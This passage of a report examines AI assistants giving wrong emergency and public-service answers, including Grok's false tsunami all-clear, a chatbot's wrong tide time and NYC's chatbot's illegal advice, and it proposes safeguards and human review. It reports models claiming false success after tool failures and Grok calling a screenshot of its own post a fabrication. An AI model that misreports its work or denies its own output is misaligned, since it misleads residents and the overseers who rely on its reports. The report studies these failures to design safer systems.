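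Four minutes after the false answer, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings covered Hawaii and parts of Alaska. X did not respond to a request for comment, so the cause is unknown, but Grok may have mixed up messages for different coasts. The National Weather Service sent separate messages for Alaska and the West Coast that evening, promised to update each within the hour, and referred other Pacific regions to the center in Hawaii.

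The evidence about Google's AI summaries is weaker. Social media users complained of inaccurate information about the warnings. One called a summary "dangerously wrong", but that user had added "+ai" to the search to make a summary appear. Google replied that its search results update quickly and that it now showed a dedicated alert to people searching for the tsunami.

The tsunami did no major damage, so anyone who believed Grok and stayed near the shore probably came to no harm. They were lucky, because nobody knew how much damage the tsunami would do when Grok answered. Other AI content that evening exaggerated the danger. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025) describes AI-generated videos of giant waves that drew millions of views. Businger blames the day's troubles in Hawaii on official communication that did not match the actual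 threat. Grok would therefore not be the only reason if residents trusted the next warning less.

### Tide times at Sully Island

Two swimmers went to Sully Island, a rocky outcrop off South Wales that people can reach on foot by a causeway at low tide, after ChatGPT told them low tide was at 9:30 a.m. They started wading back shortly before the tide came in. Gordon Hadfield, who owns a restaurant on the shore, shouted at them through a megaphone to turn back, and neither was hurt. Tangermann retells this account from the news site WalesOnline in *Two People Almost Drown After Asking ChatGPT When Low Tide Was*. The headline overstates the facts in the article, but the danger was real, since the tide there can rise by about 50 feet and cross the causeway at up to eight miles per hour.

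A correct answer required only the tide table for the right place and day, not live data, because tide tables can be calculated years ahead. Low tide comes roughly 50 minutes later each day, so a time taken from a week-old page would be almost six hours out, close to high tide. Nobody has established whether ChatGPT took the time from an old page or generated it without a source.

Even the correct tide time might not have been enough. Bro Radio reports that two women checked the tide times and followed safety advice before walking to the island with their dogs. High tide was due at 8 p.m., but when they headed for the causeway just before 5, it was already impassable. A good assistant would tell visitors when the causeway is safe to cross, even if they asked only about low tide.

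People also get cut off at Sully Island without using AI. RNLI's *Eight people rescued from Sully Island in five days*, a news release from the lifeboat charity, doesn't mention chatbots. In a survey described in Bangor University's *Warning to beach goers about the threat of tidal cut off*, 15% of the British public had some experience of being cut off by the tide, and 38% didn't know that it typically comes in twice a day. So the case can't show that assistants have made such incidents more common. But one of the swimmers told a reporter that he had relied on ChatGPT, which links its wrong answer to a dangerous decision.

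### A hurricane graphic in Alabama

In October 2026 Hurricane Isaias struck the US Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm. An emergency manager in one Alabama county wanted people to focus on the local risk, so he asked an AI chatbot for help and published the graphic it produced. The graphic showed where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong winds, might threaten the coast. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, told Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, that a meteorologist had told her the graphic was "not meteorologically accurate".

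The story is therefore third-hand. It leaves out which county was involved and what was wrong with the graphic, and nobody is known to have changed their plans because of the graphic. Still, the person responsible for keeping residents informed missed the error. Professionals often accept automated output too readily, a tendency called automation bias.

Residents would have had little reason to doubt the graphic. Before landfall, the emergency manager in Mobile County urged people to get updates from a trusted source such as the National Weather Service rather than social media (Duggins, 2026, *Alabama emergency manager urges residents not to use social media for updates*). Bittle does not connect Mobile County with the graphic. The advice was sensible, but most people would count their own county's emergency manager as a trusted source too.

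There may be more cases like this one. Bittle reports that most emergency management agencies don't let employees use generative AI, but that Myers and most other experts think its use is already widespread. Employees who use a banned tool are unlikely to report its mistakes.

### New York City's business chatbot

The best-documented failure of an official assistant comes from outside the water sector. In the fall of 2023, New York City launched a chatbot on its website to answer questions from business owners. The chatbot was built on Microsoft's cloud platform.

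In early 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested New York City's AI chatbot. When they asked whether landlords had to accept tenants on rental assistance, it answered that they did not. Refusing such tenants has been illegal in the city since 2008, with some exceptions, as Quartz notes. The chatbot also answered that employers could take a cut of workers' tips. The following week, it suggested that a business could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and that a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites, according to Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot*.

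Mayor Eric Adams conceded that some of the New York City chatbot's answers were wrong but kept it online. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the site began telling visitors not to treat the chatbot's responses as legal or professional advice. In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover general city services.

New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology* (2025) shows how hard it was to tell whether the bot had improved. In July and August 2025 users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated only 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of the feedback was negative, while the city put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses. Both figures are consistent with the same 50 complaints:

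50 ÷ 70 = 71%, and 50 ÷ 2,200 = 2.3%.

Neither figure measures how often the answers were wrong, because about 97% of questions drew no rating and users, though good at reporting unhelpful answers, often can't recognize false ones. A shopkeeper who got plausible but illegal advice, for example, had no reason to complain.

The city also put the bot's accuracy above 95%. The auditors recalculated it using all the questions asked, instead of the smaller number the city had used, and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. They also found that small changes in wording affected the replies. The bot gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but it gave a detailed one when they moved the word "kid" to the end. Even "nyc" and "NYC" could produce different results. This would have most affected residents who write hurriedly or speak English as a second language.

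In January 2026 New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the city's chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings. The city had taken it down by February 4, about 22 months after the first report of its errors, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). No business is known to have broken the law by following its advice. The recorded harm is to the city's budget and credibility, though the loss of credibility is inferred from angry users and bad press, because nobody measured whether trust in the city changed.

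### Drinking water and river floods

News and web searches found no documented case of someone acting on an assistant's wrong answer about drinking water or a boil-water notice. A search of the incident databases by topic might still find one. The closest published complaint is a more general commentary, Route Fifty's *When AI explains local government, authority gets blurred* (2026), which describes AI summaries that give outdated local guidance or attribute a local policy to the wrong level of government.

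AI misinformation has been reported in river floods, but no report describes a resident who was misled about the water level. During the deadly Texas floods of July 2025, Grok blamed federal budget cuts for inadequate warnings and later called a screenshot of its own post a fabrication. These posts could mislead people about who was at fault, but not about whether to leave. *Fannin County Officials Warn of AI-Driven Misinformation During Catastrophic Flood Recovery* (2026), from the little-known outlet Focal News, reports that Georgia officials warned about AI-generated misinformation in general, but it does not trace the problem to an assistant's answer.

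This offers little reassurance, because harm from a chatbot's answer can easily go unrecorded. Grok's false cancellation became known because Grok replied in public, where anyone could take a screenshot. At Sully Island, the danger came within hours and a man with a megaphone was watching. But most people ask about their tap water in private. If they fall ill, it may be days later, and a doctor is unlikely to ask what a chatbot told them. Harm from lead takes even longer to show.

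Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 households under boil-water notices ask an assistant in a year, and 5% of them (500) get false reassurance. If half of those drink the water, and someone falls ill in one in 50 of the households that do, there are five cases of illness. If each case has a 1% chance of reaching the press as an AI story, the chance that none does is 0.99^5, or about 95%. With no illnesses it would be 100%, so an empty record barely distinguishes a safe assistant from one that makes five people ill.

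Incident databases depend heavily on press coverage, so they tend to miss the same cases. They also mix different kinds of events. The AI Incident Database's *Grok AI* page lists AI-generated images of the Hollywood sign on fire, while OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Misinformation About Bondi Beach Terror Attack* (2025) concerns false claims about a shooting. Readers can use these databases to learn how assistants fail, but they can't work out how often assistants fail by counting the entries.

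### How many people rely on the answers?

There seems to be no good survey of how many people ask assistants about flood warnings or tap water, or of how often they check the answers. The nearest figure is for news. In June 2025 the Reuters Institute reported that roughly 7% of people used AI chatbots for news each week, as did about 15% of those under 25. Use has probably grown since then, and people may behave differently when a flood threatens. Arizona's Waterbot received thousands of questions, but its logs don't record what people did with the answers.

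A wrong phone number in Salem, Oregon, gives better evidence that some people act on these answers without checking them. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* reports that Google's AI summaries gave the wrong number for the city's non-emergency police line. According to AARP, the number belonged to the husband of Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher, and he started getting voicemails about erratic drivers. The voicemails can't show what share of searchers relied on the answer, since anyone who checked it would have called the police instead.

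Adding links doesn't guarantee that people will check them. Chirag Shah, who studies information systems at the University of Washington, told AARP that links can make matters worse by giving "a false sense of validity". This fits the finding by Walters and colleagues that a search assistant often cites a page it has not opened. Warnings about errors help only if people notice them. Gregory reports in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that Google plays down such warnings on medical answers.

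The style of an answer may also affect how far people trust it. Texas Connect (2025) describes University of Texas research in which people often found AI-written emergency messages more credible than human-written ones. Junfeng Jiao, one of the researchers, thinks age has a large influence. The article also cites a Pearl.com report that about 40% of Gen Z and millennials trust AI more than humans in most cases. Pearl.com sells AI services, so it has an interest in that result, and answers to a general question about trust don't predict whether someone would ignore a siren.

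One plausible reason for the credibility result is that the AI messages were clearer. Bittle points out that emergency managers tend to write in jargon and leave things out. But an assistant can write just as clearly when its facts are wrong. Grok's tsunami answer gave an exact time, the responsible agency and a reason for the cancellation, details that people normally take as signs that someone has checked. The Texas research measured how credible the messages seemed, so it can't show how many people would have stayed on the beach.

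Checking is also harder for people who haven't received the official notice. Many Atlanta residents missed the boil-water advisory of May 2026, according to Axios. If one of them had asked an assistant and it had wrongly said there was no advisory, they would have had no official notice on their phone to check the answer against.

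## Which design measures reduce wrong answers?

Some people act on an assistant's answer without checking it, so developers need to catch errors before the answer reaches the user. The most promising measures use ordinary code to look up the address, fetch the notice, check its date and copy its figures, leaving the LLM only the parts that need language. The order of these steps matters because a later step usually can't detect an earlier mistake. For example, a reply about the wrong town can still be current, well sourced and correctly copied.

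### Finding the address and the supplier

An assistant that knows only the user's city may look up the wrong water supplier. During one Atlanta advisory, boil-water robocalls reached people in neighboring Gwinnett County, whose water system has no connection to Atlanta's. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution noted that some addresses in nearby counties list Atlanta as their city, though one county reported hundreds of calls from places clearly outside the Atlanta mailing area.

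The remedy is to ask for a street address and have code look it up on a map of service areas. EPA (2026) maps more than 44,000 community water systems. About 60% of the areas come from utilities, state agencies and similar sources, and EPA modeled the other 40%. Software can query the map through EPA's *Water_System_Boundaries*. In that dataset, the areas that EPA did not model cover 85% of people on public water. For the modeled areas, EPA (2025) reports that its model was correct 98% of the time on data it was not trained on. EPA warns against treating modeled boundaries as exact, and a household with a private well may fall inside one.

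To answer a question about a notice, the assistant needs to know the notice's boundary as well as the right supplier, because a notice often covers only part of a supplier's area. One from the Florida utility Toho applied to four street addresses (Toho's *Lifted* (2026)). Some utilities already publish these boundaries. The City of Toledo, for instance, lets residents search a map of active advisories by address.

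Even an official boundary can be wrong. The City of Chula Vista, California, told residents that a water company's advisory map had mistakenly included a large part of the city. Ireland's national water company once sent notices to the wrong part of a county, according to The Irish Times' *Irish Water issued boil water notices to wrong area of Co Galway*. An assistant that relies on such a map will repeat the error to everyone who asks until somebody corrects the map.

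### Classifying the question and fetching live values

The assistant next has to recognize that "Can I drink it yet?" is about present conditions. If it treats this as a general question, it will answer from training text or an old document. Nakarmi and colleagues used a small LLM to sort questions by the kind of reasoning they need, but for notices it is more useful to sort them by whether the answer could change within hours. Code should check the notice feed unless the question is clearly general, because skipping a needed lookup can falsely reassure the user, while an unnecessary one adds only a moment's delay.

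Letting the model decide whether to call a tool is risky because it may skip a call it needs. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in fields such as medicine and law. In 750 of them, the model needed a tool, which returned a value different from the one the model was likely to remember. The best model, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result properly in 86.3% of these 750 tasks and skipped the call in 11.8%. The other models skipped it in 12% to 29%. Newer models probably skip fewer calls, but developers can prevent skipped calls by writing code that always makes the call.

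That would still leave some errors. When Grok-4.3 called the tool, it ignored the result or added invented data about 2% of the time. None of the tasks concerned water. Soni chose values likely to make models rely on memory, so the rates for notices may well be lower.

Stormwise, Fadurudeen's severe-weather assistant, fetches alerts in code before it calls the model. In his replay, this prevented false reassurance, while a disclosure instruction did not. But Stormwise gives the model only a few fields, such as the event name, severity and headline. It leaves out the official instructions, so the model has to supply the advice itself.

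The code also needs to keep "no alert found" separate from "alerts not checked", as Fadurudeen recommends. For a city outside the National Weather Service's coverage, Stormwise labels the location "unsupported" instead of giving the model an empty list.

### Rejecting test, expired and undated records

An official record can be about the wrong event. The Atlanta Department of Watershed Management (2026) announced on May 4 that it had lifted a boil-water advisory in Fairburn and South Fulton. It lifted two more there on July 2 and July 18. When both cities were under an advisory again in October, all three announcements were still true, and each matched a search for "South Fulton boil water advisory lifted". An assistant could have cited any of them and wrongly told residents that they no longer needed to boil their water.

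To prevent this, the code has to check that the announcement ends the advisory now in question. Requiring a date would not be enough. When the Atlanta Department of Watershed Management lifted an advisory in July, it gave the date it had issued that advisory, so software could match the announcement to the advisory. The area has to match as well. The department's July 2 announcement covered only customers on two named roads.

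The code should also ignore expected end times. According to the Atlanta Department of Watershed Management's *Boil Water Advisory Still In Effect for City of South Fulton* (2026), the department expected to lift the July advisory by 4 p.m., pending test results, and lifted it at 3 p.m. In October, it lifted the Atlanta part of an advisory at 3:30 p.m., two and a half hours later than expected, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Boil water advisory lifted for Atlanta; still in place for metro areas* (2026).

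Weather alerts are easier to filter because code can drop any alert whose status field isn't "Actual", as Fadurudeen did to remove test messages from his data. Toho's page is harder to filter because it lists "lifted", "extended" and "in effect" notices one above another, and a program that splits the page into passages could retrieve any of them. Someone at the utility has to enter the status, times and area as separate fields. If a record lacks a date, the safest course is to reject it and hand the question to a person.

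### Copying figures and showing their source

An LLM can miscopy a number even when it has the right record. In *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, Solatorio (2025) proposes checking each number when it is displayed. Each record has an identifier, a measure, a place, a time, a value and a unit. The LLM tags each number with the identifier of its source record. Code then compares the number with that record and marks it as verified only if they match. If the record gives a lead result of 12 µg/L, a tagged "12" is marked as verified and a tagged "21" gets a warning. An untagged "12" gets neither, even though it is correct.

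The LLM can't fake the mark, because the display code adds it. Solatorio proves that a verified number always matches a record under the chosen matching rule. That rule needs care, because if it allowed rounding to whole numbers, a disinfectant dose of 0.53 mg/L could appear as a verified "1". A match also doesn't show that the record is for the right town. Solatorio warns that users may take the mark as a guarantee of the whole answer.

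A few standard questions allow a stricter design, in which code inserts the value and unit into a fixed sentence and the LLM never writes the number. An operator's dose calculator can work the same way and require the operator to choose gallons or liters before it runs.

The reply should show the source, the unit, when someone took the measurement or issued the notice, and when the assistant checked it. A manager can spot a month-old reading if the reply says "62% full, measured September 12, checked today" rather than just "62% full". The dates help only users who read them, and most of the evidence on links and disclaimers suggests that many people won't.

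### Requiring evidence for a claim

The best experimental results for any of these measures come from *Failure-Transparent Agents* by Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026). They wrote 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed and the model could see the failure. For example, a web page had timed out or the only available data was stale. They called it a false success when the model claimed that the blocked action or task had succeeded.

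Six models answered every task twice under three sets of instructions. The first asked only for an accurate and helpful response. The second also prohibited unsupported claims and told the model to disclose the problem. The third required four labeled fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. People graded all 3,600 responses.

| Measure | Basic instructions | Told to disclose | Four fields required |
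|---|---|---|---|
| False success, all six models | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| Invented details, all six models | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful responses, all six models | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

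The plain instruction worked well on some models and poorly on others, while the four fields kept every model at or below 2%. A model that has to fill in an "evidence" field when it has no evidence is probably less likely to write a confident conclusion next to it. Zhu and colleagues can't confirm that explanation, because the wording, the rules and the format all changed together.

The 22.8% figure depends heavily on how users phrased their requests. In the first three models tested, false success under the basic instructions reached 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers and was close to zero when the request was neutral. Residents often want a plain yes or no about their water, so the fixed-choice result may be the relevant one.

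The tasks were artificial, and each response seems to have had only one grader, who could often tell from the format which instructions the model had received. Zhu and colleagues included no tasks in which the tool worked, so they can't show whether the four fields would make an assistant withhold good answers. Most importantly for water notices, the model could always see that the tool had failed. If a broken feed returned an empty list instead, the model could truthfully enter "no notices returned" as evidence and still mislead the user.

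A separate check of the finished draft can catch some of the remaining errors. It has to come last because some systems, such as the one by Nakarmi and colleagues, list supported claims and then rewrite them in friendlier language, which could change their meaning. Code can block a draft that says an advisory is over when the record's status is "in force", provided the draft also states its conclusion in a fixed field. Free text is much harder to check. Neither Fadurudeen's keyword search nor a second LLM without independent evidence proved reliable.

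### Approved text

For official instructions, the assistant can display text that the utility has approved in advance instead of generating its own. This prevents the LLM from mixing instructions from different utilities, which can vary. Atlanta Department of Watershed Management's *Boil Water Advisory Remains in Effect for Customers in South Fulton* (2026) tells customers to boil water for at least one minute. Toledo tells residents to run the taps for at least three minutes and then boil the water for three minutes.

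Instructions for the end of a notice vary too. In *The Drinking Water Advisory has ended* (2026), the City of Maple Plain, Minnesota, asks residents to run each cold tap for five minutes or until the water is noticeably colder. Toho told its customers they did not need to clean or replace their water filters. An answer that blended these instructions would not match either utility's notice.

Approved text doesn't help if the code selects the wrong passage, such as advice to boil water when the problem is lead. Approved answers also can't cover every follow-up question. Utilities could prepare answers about baby formula, ice and pets, and pass other questions to a person.

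### When should the assistant hand over?

Suppose a wrong answer has cost C, a handover has cost H, and a right answer costs nothing. If the probability of error is p, the average cost of answering is p × C. The assistant should answer only if

p × C < H, or p < H ÷ C.

If a wrong answer costs 100 times as much as a handover, p must be below 1 ÷ 100, or 1%.

The assistant needs a stricter error limit for saying that a notice has ended than for saying that it is still in force. Suppose a handover carries a penalty of 1. Wrongly saying that the notice has ended might carry a penalty of 100, because someone may drink contaminated water. Wrongly saying that it is still in force might carry a penalty of 5, because the family boils water for an extra evening. With these penalties, the assistant may say that a notice has ended only if the chance of being wrong is below 1%, but may say that it is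 still in force if the chance is up to 20%. These penalties are invented, and a utility would have to choose its own.

The penalty for handover, H, depends on what the user gets. If the assistant passes people to a phone line that closes at 5 p.m., H rises in the evening, and the rule permits riskier answers when nobody is there to correct them. Passing people to a page or recorded message that staff keep current overnight avoids this.

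It is very hard to show that an error rate is below 1%, because a utility would need roughly 300 independent cases in a row with no mistakes. A system with a true error rate of 1% would get through 299 such cases without an error about 5% of the time, since 0.99^299 is about 0.05. Fadurudeen's production system gave no false reassurance in 66 cases, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate still extends up to 5.5%. A hundred questions about one burst main aren't a hundred independent cases, because a single wrong map could make all the answers wrong.

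An average can also hide the moments that matter. Suppose a feed works 99% of the time, with a 0.2% error rate, and fails the other 1%, when half the answers are wrong. The overall rate is

0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 50% = 0.7%.

That passes the 1% test as a yearly average, but during a failure the rate is 50 times the limit. The assistant therefore has to apply the rule to its current state.

Asking a model how confident it is doesn't reliably identify wrong answers, since models in the water-engineering exam gave high confidence ratings to many of theirs. A probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Lawson contrasts a statistician who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads after 100 flips with a pundit who gives 50% for a match between two obscure teams that have never met. Like the pundit, a utility with only a few past notices to test on has little evidence for any probability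 it assigns.

In practice, a list of conditions is more dependable than an estimated probability for deciding when the assistant should answer. It answers only if it has an exact address, a feed that has just passed a test, and a dated record that covers the address. If any of these is missing, it hands the question over. Testers can then concentrate on how often answers are wrong when all the conditions hold.

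### "Has the boil-water notice for my street ended?"

Suppose a resident of Palmetto, Georgia, asks this at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, October 13, 2026. Suppose also that Atlanta's water department publishes a feed of its notices, with a status, a time and a boundary for each. This example uses real events and an imaginary feed.

WSB-TV reported that the advisory covered only small portions of the city of Palmetto, so the assistant first asks for the street address. The word "ended" shows that the question is about present conditions, so code queries the feed without consulting the LLM.

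It finds four records. The first, a July 18 announcement, ends an older advisory, so the code rejects it. The second, from October 11, opens the current advisory. The third, from 3:30 p.m. that Tuesday, lifts that advisory in southwest and northwest Atlanta, but the address is outside that boundary. The fourth keeps the advisory in force in parts of five other cities, and its boundary includes the address.

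The code selects the approved text and fills in the blanks: "No. The advisory issued on October 11 is still in force at your address. Boil water for at least one minute before drinking it. Source: Atlanta Department of Watershed Management, checked October 13, 5:02 p.m." The LLM could help with a follow-up question, but it doesn't write this reply.

The department had lifted the advisory in the remaining cities by Wednesday morning, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Boil water advisory lifted for South Fulton and nearby cities* (2026). If the resident asks again, the code looks for a record that lifts the October 11 advisory, covers the address and is newer than the last "in force" record. It replies that the advisory has ended only if it finds such a record, and it includes the department's approved instructions for using the taps again.

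A failed feed can take several forms, and the code should treat none of them as good news.

| What the code receives | What it shows | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A current "in force" record for the address | The notice continues | Approved "still in force" text |
| A record that lifts this notice at the address | The notice has ended | Approved "ended" text |
| An error or no response | Nothing | Handover |
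| An empty list | Nothing, because the resident has heard of a notice | Handover |
| Only the July 18 announcement | An older notice ended | Handover |

An empty list of notices is the most dangerous result. One safeguard is to keep a permanent dummy notice at a made-up address and request it with every query. If the dummy is missing, the feed is broken. But even if the dummy arrives, staff may have deleted the real notice or entered the wrong area. The resident's question suggests that there was a notice, so the code should require a record that it ended.

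Handover also has the lowest average penalty. If half of all notices have ended by the time people ask, guessing "ended" has an average penalty of 0.5 × 100 = 50, and guessing "still in force" has an average penalty of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The penalty for a handover is 1.

The handover text should still protect the household: "I can't check notices right now. If you were told to boil your water, keep boiling it until the department announces that the advisory is over." It should end with a link to the official map and a phone number. Someone who relies on this text during an outage may boil water for longer than necessary but won't drink untested water.

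### Switching the assistant off during an incident

Even when the feed works, staff sometimes know more than it contains, as they did before Atlanta's late notice in May. They need a switch that immediately replaces every answer about water safety with a fixed message, such as "We are investigating low pressure in the southwest. Check this page before drinking tap water." They could also use it if they learned that a published map was wrong.

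The switch should turn off generated answers about the incident but leave the chat window open. Closing the whole service would send more people to the phone lines at the busiest time, and some would ask ChatGPT instead. Bill payments can continue. If the switch covers only questions that the software classifies as about safety, it might miss questions such as "Why is my water brown?", so the fixed message should appear at the top of every conversation.

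There seems to be no published test of such a switch. The switch works only if someone has the authority to use it at 3 a.m. and remembers that the assistant exists. It also stops only the utility's own assistant. General-purpose assistants will keep answering, and the utility can only respond by keeping its public notice page clear, dated and current.

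## How much can human checking and testing establish?

Staff can thoroughly check the approved texts and documents behind an assistant, but they can't read every answer it gives to thousands of residents a day. They can read a sample to estimate how often it is wrong, but usually only after users have acted on the answers. A fairly small number of tests before launch can rule out a high error rate, but ruling out a low one takes thousands. The results apply only to the version that staff tested.

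### Who can check what?

Human review means checking by a qualified person, before or after an answer reaches the user. Users can also check answers for themselves.

| Kind of check | What the person reads | Workable volume | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Approved texts, documents and instructions | Unlimited, because staff read each text once | Misses errors in choosing the text |
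| Live approval | Every draft, before the user sees it | Perhaps 100 or 200 answers a day per reviewer | Cost and delay |
| Sampling afterwards | Some of the logged answers | Unlimited, but the share shrinks as use grows | Usually too late for the user |
| Checking by the user | The user's own answer | Every answer, in principle | Users often can't tell |

At two minutes per answer, approving 5,000 answers a day would take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts without a break. Most of the evidence on live approval comes from medicine, where doctors approve AI drafts. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up consultations, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a simulation, editing each note took an average of 4.5 minutes. Omissions were especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to think of what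 is missing. Someone approving water answers would have the same trouble with a draft that says to boil drinking water but doesn't mention ice.

AI drafts don't always save reviewers time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians almost always had to edit AI-drafted replies to patients, and that the time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing such drafts than writing a reply themselves.

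A utility's reviewer would also be looking for much rarer errors. Someone who finds a mistake in most notes has a reason to stay alert, but someone checking an assistant that is wrong 1% of the time would see 99 good answers for every bad one. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed clinicians, who reported an average verification rate of only 70% for AI drafts, though most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. Those who trusted the tools more checked less completely, but the survey can't show whether they were complacent or sensibly skipping safe passages.

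Live approval therefore suits small numbers of consequential answers. Approving the answers to an operator's 20 dosing questions a day would take a colleague 90 minutes, at 4.5 minutes each. Live approval doesn't suit a resident who wants to know at 11 p.m. whether to boil the water.

Checking by users costs the utility nothing, but people are poor at it. Digital Health Insights describes an MIT study in which readers compared answers to medical questions without knowing the source, and preferred the AI's answers to doctors' even when the AI was wrong. Users can check a notice more easily than medical advice if the assistant links to a map on which they can find the street, but a link to the utility's home page helps much less.

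### What a 2% sample finds

Suppose an assistant gives 5,000 answers a day and 1% of them are materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to change what someone does. That makes 50 errors. A reviewer who reads a random 2% will meet about one of them:

5,000 × 2% × 1% = 1.

On more than a third of days the reviewer will meet none, since 0.99^100 is about 0.37.

Sampling by consequence puts more of the reading where an error could do the most harm. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 answers concern a chemical dose, an evacuation or whether the water is safe now, and that 10 of the 50 errors are among them. A random sample includes only five of these answers a day, so the reviewer finds one of the dangerous errors about every five days. If the reviewer spends 80 of the 100 readings on this group, the expected number is

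80 ÷ 250 × 10 = 3.2 a day,

or 16 times as many. With two and a half times the staff, the utility could read all 250.

The other 20 readings should still be chosen at random, because software that picks out dangerous questions will miss some, such as "Tastes funny since last night". The utility can't report the raw result as its error rate, because the reviewer would find about 3.4 errors in 100 readings even though the assistant is wrong only 1% of the time. Staff have to calculate the error rate for each group separately and weight it by the group's size.

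In the medical pilot reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors reviewed 356 of 7,545 AI-written notes (4.7%). They looked for accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. A utility could record reviewers' findings in the same way, so that a false all-clear counts as more serious than a wrong office closing time.

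Staff should also use events to decide which answers to check. If a utility issues a boil-water notice at 6 p.m. for a pressure loss that began at 2 p.m., staff can search the log for everyone in the area who got a reassuring answer in those four hours. That helps only if the assistant can still reach them, for instance through an open chat or a phone number they chose to give.

### Automation bias

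These calculations assume that a reviewer who reads a wrong answer will notice that it is wrong. Automation bias makes this less likely, because it can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice or miss a problem that the machine did not flag.

Even trained users can be misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors' leading diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the doctors who got error-free suggestions. If the two groups did equally well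 on the three cases without planted errors, the doctors given flawed suggestions were right on about 62% of the other three.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT. The trial did not include doctors working without AI, so part of the gap between the groups may reflect the good advice that one group missed, as well as the influence of the bad advice.

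Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment, without an LLM, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Wrong advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, choosing questions that their AI tool nearly always got wrong. In one of the five experiments, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI, but only 3% of the time when they could ask for its advice. In another, access to AI raised average confidence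 from 29.6 to 75.9 and cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. With small rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones, people with access to AI asked it less and got more answers right, but they still declined far less often than people without it. Call-center workers at a utility pass a question to a scientist when they recognize that they don't know the answer, so this effect could lead them to pass on fewer questions.

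Reviewers also need to learn when they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an LLM that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people followed the accurate model 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate model 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%. The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible, which a utility wouldn't tell its assistant. But a reviewer who never finds out whether the answers they approved were right is in much the same position as the group without feedback.

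Not all studies find automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine that did and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker where experts did tasks that matched their real work, and many of the other participants had little reason to review the AI's suggestions properly. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where software could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, though the comparison doesn't show how they would have handled a wrong one.

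Water scientists reviewing answers about their own network will probably do better than students or people answering film trivia, but the mammogram result is a reason not to rely on that advantage.

### What makes a check independent?

A check is independent if the reviewer could realistically reach a different answer from the assistant's. The reviewer needs access to the source data, enough time, competence and the authority to reject the answer.

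A reviewer who sees only the draft and the passage it cites will approve an accurate quotation from the neighboring town's report on lead. To catch the error, the reviewer needs the address and the service-area map. For questions about a notice, the reviewer also needs to be able to call the control room. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of errors will together miss 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but if both use the same wrong map, both will miss every error it causes.

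The time available for checking matters because people defer to an AI more when checking is hard. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. More errors will get through if approving an answer takes one click but rejecting it means filling in a form.

Reviewers need to know the subject of the answers they check. Someone from the billing office can confirm a payment date but may not know that boiling water does not remove lead. Reviewers also need the authority to withhold an answer immediately, even when 300 people are waiting and a manager wants the queue cleared. Their legal position if they approve a wrong answer is a separate question.

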